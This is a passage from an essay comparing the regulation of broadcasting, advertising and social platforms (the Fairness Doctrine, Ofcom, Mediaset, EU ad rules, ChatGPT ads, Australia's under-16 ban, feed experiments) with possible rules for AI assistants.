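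Keeping the doctrine would probably not have prevented the influence of Fox News, because it applied mainly to stations that broadcast over the air and Fox News is a cable channel. Some people nevertheless blame the doctrine's repeal for partisan television. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, used the channel's staggered arrival in American towns to estimate that it raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. They calculated that it persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured its audience.

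### Due impartiality in Britain

Britain still requires broadcasters, but not newspapers, to treat news and matters of political controversy with due impartiality. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not represent every view or give each side equal time. A broadcaster can present one view in one programme and balance it in another of the same series.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the rule after a programme has aired. In 2019 it fined RT, a channel funded by the Russian state, £200,000 for seven programmes, mostly about the war in Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. In 2025 the High Court overturned Ofcom's rulings against GB News over programmes in which Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a member of Parliament, had reported breaking news. The judge found that Ofcom had blurred its own distinction between news and current affairs.

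British television is full of political argument despite its duty of balance, which weakens the claim that such a duty must silence broadcasters. But the duty can mislead people. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for its governing body and criticised the BBC for giving too much weight to people who denied well-established findings on climate change. Under a duty of balance, someone has to decide whether a question is still open. For AI assistants, that would include many questions Ofcom never faces, such as what a woman owes a brother who cheats on his taxes.

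The duty also applies to whole channels across the whole country, so researchers can't easily estimate its effect on people's values by comparing regions with and without it. The case for it is mostly that voters should hear the main opposing views somewhere, which is a good argument even if nobody can measure the benefit.

### Public broadcasters and a private owner

A government can also create a broadcaster that does not have to attract audiences for profit. The BBC, a public corporation since 1927, gets most of its money from a licence fee that households pay to watch television. Editors decide what to air, but ministers set the fee and renew the BBC's charter, so they can pressure the broadcaster without giving it orders.

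The BBC's independence has varied. During the General Strike of 1926, its head, John Reith, kept the Archbishop of Canterbury's appeal for a settlement off the air for several days. For years after the Second World War, the BBC broadcast no discussion of any issue that Parliament was due to debate within the next two weeks. This "Fourteen-Day Rule" limited the pace of public argument. It protected politicians from having to respond to broadcasts about a question before they had debated it themselves, although people could read about it in newspapers. The government gave up the rule in late 1956, when the Suez crisis had made it look absurd.

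*The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) used the spread of television across Norway in the 1960s and 1970s, which depended largely on geography, and found that public broadcasting could increase turnout. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* found that after Norway liberalised broadcasting in 1981, commercial cable television reduced turnout in local elections, especially by drawing less educated people away from political news. These studies do not show that public television is always better for civic life.

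Canada had the opposite pattern. Until 1958 each television market had either a public or a private station, never both. The economists Mathias Bühler and Andrew Dickens found that public television reduced turnout by 2.1 percentage points compared with districts that had no television, as 190researchblog reports in *National Content, Local Consequences*. Their working paper, *From Couch to Poll*, attributes the difference to content, since public stations concentrated on national affairs while private ones carried local news that mattered more to voters choosing a representative. On this evidence, what a service offers and displaces matters more than who owns it. A publicly owned AI assistant could therefore have the same faults as a private one if its designers focused on the wrong things.

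Ownership mattered more in Italy. The Constitutional Court ended the state's monopoly over local broadcasting in 1976, but Parliament passed no general law on private television until 1990. In between, Silvio Berlusconi built national networks by sending tapes to local stations, which played them at the same time. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2015) compares places that could receive his network, Mediaset, before 1985 with places that could not. At the time, Mediaset showed only light entertainment, and Berlusconi did not enter politics until 1994.

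Italians in places with early access to Silvio Berlusconi's television network were more likely to vote for his party in 1994, and the difference lasted through five elections. In a 2019 paper, Durante and colleagues traced the effect to the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. Those who had watched as children had weaker cognitive skills and were less civic-minded as adults. The researchers think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric.

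By 1994 most Italians could watch Mediaset's news programmes, so favourable coverage of Berlusconi can't easily explain why places with early access differed politically from the rest. Regulators enforcing political balance would have found nothing to correct in quiz shows and films. This political difference is the best historical evidence that a medium can change people's politics through years of apparently harmless use. However, places with early reception may also have differed in ways the researchers did not fully capture, and poorer schooling might help produce a similar pattern.

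Public ownership was not a dependable counterweight. In 2002, Prime Minister Berlusconi publicly accused two journalists and a comedian at the state broadcaster, RAI, of making "criminal use" of public television. RAI soon dropped their programmes. A government that builds its own AI assistant would need stronger protection for the people who set its defaults.

### How far the comparison with AI assistants goes

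The scarcity argument does not apply to AI assistants, because launching one takes no frequency from anyone else. The reasoning in *Red Lion* is therefore of little use to American legislators. *Tornillo* is the closer precedent, if courts treat an assistant's answers as speech. Only a few assistants are popular, and the newspaper market in that case was similarly concentrated, but the Court did not think this justified a right of reply. Britain's duty now rests on a statute and a judgement about what voters need, so Parliament could in principle extend something like it to assistants.

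The comparison between broadcasting and AI holds better when it comes to the small number of suppliers. The FCC could reach most viewers through a few networks and their affiliated stations, much as a regulator could reach most users of AI assistants through a few companies. But the FCC could also threaten to take away a station's licence, and in most democracies AI companies don't need a licence to operate.

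Broadcasts are much easier to inspect than an assistant's conversations. The residents of Jackson could see WLBT cut off a programme about civil rights, and Ofcom could play back RT's bulletins. An assistant's conversations are private, so a regulator would need the company's records to check what it said. A series of programmes can balance one view with another because the audience can watch all of it. An assistant could give one user only arguments for family loyalty and another only arguments for obeying the law, and its conversations would still look impartial on average.

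Auditors of AI assistants have an advantage over Ofcom because they can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times and count how often each consideration comes up. They could detect a slant of a few percentage points that no viewer of a single programme would notice. But their test accounts would lack a real user's years of stored memories, so the auditors would see the assistant's default behaviour more clearly than its personalised behaviour.

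National borders also protect a government's policy less than they once did. South Africa could keep television out as long as signals faded over distance, but a cheap satellite dish was enough to overcome that limit. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority got OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and that more people used tools to get around the block. A state with extensive censorship can enforce a block more effectively, but few democracies would want that kind of censorship. Borders matter less for rules about how a company designs its product, because a company that wants to sell in a large market will usually comply.

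Assistants also arrive almost everywhere at once. Television took more than a decade to reach all of America, so researchers could compare counties that had it with counties that didn't yet. A company can change its assistant's defaults for a billion people in a day. Governments could recreate the useful part of the freeze by requiring companies to introduce major changes in different regions on randomly chosen dates and to give researchers the data. Companies already release many features in stages, so this need not burden them much. But the effect on turnout that Gentzkow found built up over decades, and with only a few months between regions, researchers would see only the changes that appear quickly.

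## What happened with advertising and social platforms

Broadcasting regulators mostly tried to control when a new medium was introduced and how balanced its programmes were. Advertising law limits how much paid persuasion people encounter, whom it may target and which subjects it may cover. Social platforms grew for years with few such limits, and governments are now trying to impose them on services that billions of people already use. AI assistants are in a similar position. The most popular one has carried advertisements since February 2026.

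### Limits on minutes and on audiences

The European Union has capped television advertising since 1989. The current rule, adopted in 2018, limits commercials to 20% of the time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. (144 minutes) and 20% of the time between 6 p.m. and midnight (72 minutes). The previous rule allowed at most 12 minutes in any hour, so the change let broadcasters move more commercials into the hours when most people watch.

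A regulator can enforce the 20% cap on commercials by timing them, because they are separate from the programmes around them. Product placement, such as a company paying for its car to appear in a drama, does not count towards the cap, although broadcasters must disclose it and keep it out of children's programmes. The cap therefore gives advertisers a reason to move their persuasion into the programmes. A cap on labelled advertisements in AI assistants could similarly encourage companies to sell mentions inside the answers.

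Other laws protect a particular audience. Since 1980 Quebec has banned commercial advertising aimed at children under 13. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two in 1989, largely because young children cannot recognise an attempt to persuade them. The economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis compared families in Quebec and Ontario and estimated that the ban made French-speaking households with children 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week.

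English-speaking children in Montreal could still watch American channels. The marketing researcher Marvin Goldberg found that the more they watched these channels, the more toys they recognised and the more sugary children's cereals they had at home. Sweden had the same problem with its ban on television advertising aimed at children under 12. A channel broadcasting from London could reach Swedish children, and in 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden could not apply its ban to broadcasts from other member states.

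These studies suggest that a limit on targeting can work when it changes what children see. They measured fast-food purchases, not values, so they do not show that the bans changed what children care about.

### Paid political persuasion

Britain bans political advertising on television and radio, including by campaign groups. In 2005 Animal Defenders International wanted to air a commercial that showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared commercials refused it because the group's aims were political, although the commercial mainly appealed to viewers' moral sense.

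The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that rich groups could otherwise buy a dominant position in public debate, and that judging each advertiser separately would risk arbitrary decisions. It also relied on the fact that the group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet. The dissenters objected that a democracy should not silence a small animal charity to restrain wealthy interests. The same court had reached the opposite result in 2001, when it ruled against Switzerland for keeping a commercial about factory-farmed pigs off the air.

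Evidence from the United States gives the ban some support. The economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets and found that a typical advantage in advertising raised a candidate's margin by about half a percentage point, which could decide a close election.

Parliament's ban covered only one medium, so it did little to limit political advertising as a whole once campaigners could buy it elsewhere. Britain's Electoral Commission found that digital advertising grew from 0.3% of campaigners' reported advertising spending in 2011 to 42.8% in 2017.

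The EU's regulation on political advertising, both online and offline, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label showing who paid for it, how much they paid, and which election or law it concerns. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented to its use in political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity.

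Google and Meta, the largest online sellers of political advertisements, stopped selling them in the EU rather than comply with a law meant to make political advertising more transparent. Both complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta also stopped selling advertisements about social issues. Established politicians can still reach their followers for free, but a new party or a small charity has lost a cheap way to reach strangers.

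A seller that bans political advertisements also has to recognise them. In a 2022 audit of Facebook's earlier rules, Victor Le Pochat and colleagues examined advertisements that buyers had not declared as political. Facebook missed 61% more political advertisements than it caught, and 55% of those it flagged in the United States were not political. A company that had to treat moral conversations differently would find them even harder to recognise, because a question about a brother's taxes is partly moral, partly legal and partly about money. The company might respond with a ban, as Google and Meta did, and make its assistant decline such questions altogether.

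Voters may have lost little by not seeing the advertisements. For six weeks before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues, working with Meta, removed political advertisements from the feeds of nearly 63,000 Facebook and Instagram users. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to the parties' own supporters, often to ask for money. The experiment could not show what happens when advertisements disappear for everybody, since that would also change how campaigns behave.

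### How advertisements in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Logged-in adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see them, but people on more expensive plans do not, according to OpenAI's *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026). Free users can refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that the advertising business covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers in October. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days.

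ChatGPT selects advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her past responses to advertisements. A custom language model interprets what she wants over several turns, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Advertisers never see the conversation and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

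OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels advertisements and places them apart from the answer. At launch, it did not show them to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, or in conversations near health, mental health or politics. In October it added image advertisements, initially for people generating pictures. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards meant to keep advertisements out of "emotionally vulnerable" or sensitive contexts.

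An advertisement can influence someone even if the assistant's answer stays the same. If the woman with the dishonest brother saw an advertisement for a tax lawyer below a balanced reply, she might start to see her question as a legal problem. OpenAI's safeguards may prevent this, but only if its software recognises a family crisis in a conversation that is mostly about undeclared income.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. Microsoft has shown them in Copilot since 2023, and Google sells them alongside AI-written answers in its search engine. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU or Britain. Meta's approach keeps advertising out of the assistant's answers but still uses private conversations to persuade people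 elsewhere.

### Whether anyone checks the separation

OpenAI lets outside companies examine parts of its advertising business, mostly on behalf of advertisers. Measurement firms estimate whether ads lead to sales. OpenAI also says in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that it is developing new ways to assess "brand suitability", or whether a conversation is a respectable place for a brand to appear, in pilots that involve DoubleVerify and IAS. This work can give advertisers some assurance about the conversations where their ads appear, but users have no comparable assurance about the answers they get.

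In March OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Trust is poor evidence of independence, since most shoppers in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not notice that the chatbot was promoting sponsored titles.

Outsiders could test part of the promise cheaply. Because Free users can refuse advertisements, a researcher could put the same question to two sets of otherwise similar accounts, one with advertisements and one without. Suppose a running-shoe brand appears in 20% of answers without advertisements, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. The number of answers needed from each set is

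*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

Software could collect these in a few days, if OpenAI's terms allowed it. The comparison would miss any bias from training, because both sets of accounts would share it. To detect that bias, the researcher would need to follow many brands over time and see whether ChatGPT mentioned them more often after they began advertising.

European law will help somewhat. When ChatGPT's duties as a very large search engine begin in January 2027, OpenAI will have to keep a public archive of its advertisements and pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors will check compliance with the Digital Services Act, which has no specific rule that answers must be independent of advertising. The Act's bans on targeting advertisements using sensitive data and on profiling minors for advertising apply to online platforms, not search engines.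 Data-protection law covers some of the gap.

### Europe's duties for large platforms

Facebook had been open to the general public for almost 17 years when the Digital Services Act's duties for large platforms began in August 2023. Like OpenAI from January, the companies that run these platforms must look for and reduce risks to society, including those from the systems that choose what people see. Each company writes its own yearly assessment, so it decides how thoroughly to look for these risks.

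The Act also requires each large platform to offer at least one version of its feed that does not rely on profiling, such as posts in chronological order. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram hid this option and returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, two years after the right came into force, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed.

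Enforcement has been fastest against a single, easily identified feature. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with vouchers for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU. The Commission took almost two years to reach its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025. The fine concerned misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not how X ranks posts.

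In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations made TikTok addictive, in breach of the Act. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that ends every answer with a tempting question, but a regulator would need evidence that the habit causes harm, which took years to gather for TikTok.

### Australia's first year with a minimum age of 16

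Australia has tried a simpler limit. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law set a maximum fine of A$49.5 million for companies, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double it. Children and parents face no penalty.

Platforms removed about 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia in the first half of December, according to a statement from eSafety, the country's online-safety regulator (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*). They had removed another 310,000 by March (Privacy Laws & Business, *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*). The Associated Press reported a total of 5 million by July (*Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed*, 2026). Meta says it removed 1,536,000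 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026).

These totals greatly overstate how many children left. The regulator surveyed more than 4,000 families just before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them again three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives most of the results below. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the figures for use with or without an account.

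| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most kids their age use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what others allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
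| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of ten percentage points means about 200,000 fewer children with an account. The millions of removals must include many dormant accounts, second accounts and accounts that children replaced. Some platforms had begun removing accounts while the first survey was under way, which would make the measured fall smaller than the actual one.

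Few children needed clever tricks to get around Australia's social media ban for under-16s. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Depending on the platform, 15% to 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account and 9% to 29% reported using someone else's (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)).

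Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change. Two-thirds of children said the law had not affected them. Only 20% reported a bad effect, although 44% had expected one. Since most account holders kept their accounts, this is weak evidence about what a properly enforced ban would do. Expectations should still be modest. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that broad reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

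The changes in what families consider normal are more relevant to values. In the experiment on collective traps, students stayed on TikTok partly because everyone else was there. If fewer Australian children think they are missing out, the law may be reducing that pressure even though most of them still use the platforms. eSafety cautions that publicity and conversations at school could have caused this shift even without account removals. The rise in parents who did not know about their child's use is a drawback, because a child who hides an account is less likely to ask for help.

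The regulator, eSafety, has moved slowly from persuasion to enforcement. In March it named five platforms as possible offenders in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the responsible minister said the regulator was still preparing its case. Reddit and a rights group are challenging the law in the High Court because it limits young people's political communication. The government calls that burden indirect and modest. A ban on AI assistants for under-16s would be harder to defend that way, since it would also take away a tutor and a source of information.

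The ban does not seem to have led children to use AI chatbots more. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children said they were using messaging apps, games and Pinterest more, but there was no statistically significant change in their use of chatbots.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Rules about feeds can affect people's values only if a feed's design changes what they think. The largest test took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 44,000 Facebook and Instagram users, showing some of them posts in chronological order for three months while the rest kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.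 Their polarisation and political knowledge did not detectably change. In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on eight measures of attitudes.

When the results appeared in 2023, many readers took them as evidence that algorithms have little political influence. But Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the "usual" ranking therefore contained unusually little misinformation, so the comparison may have made Meta's algorithm look better than it normally was.

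In later experiments on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension they had built to move posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 election. Seeing less hostility made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The researchers compare shifts of this size with about three years of ordinary change in these feelings in the United States.

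Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right, becoming about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. Those who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not move to the left.

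The likely reason is that the algorithm had introduced people to conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. This suggests another reading of the Meta experiments, whose participants had used ranked feeds for years before researchers removed the ranking. Those experiments measured whether turning an algorithm off reverses its influence, and it may not, even if the original influence was large. The platforms also differ, since Facebook in 2020 showed people mostly posts from friends and family, while X is much more political. On X, people's views on current issues shifted, but their party identification did not.

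### What experiments on individuals can miss

In a typical feed experiment, a few thousand people get a new feed while everyone around them keeps the old one. A simple equation shows what this leaves out:

attitude = usual attitude + *d* × *T* + *e* × *X*

*T* is 1 if a person's own feed uses the algorithm and 0 if it does not, and *X* is the share of the population whose feeds use it. Comparing two groups in the same society measures only *d*, the effect of *T*, because *X* is almost the same for both. Introducing the algorithm to everyone changes attitudes by *d* + *e*, where *e* is the effect of raising *X* from 0 to 1. If *d* were 0.2 points and *e* were 3, a perfect experiment comparing the two groups would measure a change of 0.2 points, while attitudes across the society would change by 3.2.

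Some of *e* comes from friends, who pass on what they saw. Politicians and journalists also adapt. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour posts that provoked comments, an internal report quoted a Polish party's estimate that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Poles who never opened Facebook could hear the harsher message on television. An experiment that altered a few thousand Polish feeds would not have detected this.

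Researchers can estimate the combined effect of a technology when whole communities get it at different times, as with television. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. An assistant's defaults could have similar indirect effects, for example if priests and counsellors began to copy the way it talks about family duty.

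### Which tools suit assistants

A cap on quantity works for labelled advertisements in AI assistants because a regulator can count them. It works less well for the assistants' answers, because their moral influence can't be separated out and measured in minutes. The nearest equivalent is a limit on length and speed, like the one in the experiment that held an AI to human speed, but a short answer can still leave out people it should consider, such as the brother's children.

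Age limits on assistants would run into the same difficulty as Australia's, and borrowed accounts would cause more trouble. A 14-year-old who opens TikTok on her mother's account mostly sees videos chosen for her mother. If she confides in an assistant on her mother's account, it treats her as an adult, draws on her mother's stored memories and may later reveal her questions to her mother. A gentler default for accounts that probably belong to minors would give children less reason to hide. OpenAI already predicts users' ages to decide who sees advertisements, so it could use the same predictions to decide how its assistant handles flattery or emotional attachment. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a broader duty of care that Australia's parliament has also been considering, with risk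 assessments and tools for users.

Disclosure works best when someone has paid for the message. Nobody pays for an assistant to mention taxpayers before children, so there would be no sponsor to name on a label like the EU's. A public archive is also less useful for answers than for advertisements, because the assistant writes a new answer each time. Companies could instead archive their written rules, system prompts and changes to defaults, and auditors could keep the answers to a fixed set of test questions.

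Data access for researchers would be the most valuable tool to carry over, but conversations with an assistant are far more private than posts, so access could begin with totals and with transcripts that users volunteer. Researchers should not have to depend entirely on a company's cooperation. Michael Wagner, the outside observer of Meta's 2020 experiments, described the academics' position as "independence by permission". The experiments on X needed no permission, because one used a browser extension and the other a setting that X already offered. If users had a legal right to switch off an assistant's memory or personalisation, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use it with or without those features, without the company's permission.

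People who turned off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. Someone who turns off an assistant's memory after five years will likewise keep the habits and convictions they formed with it, so companies should offer that choice before the first conversation.
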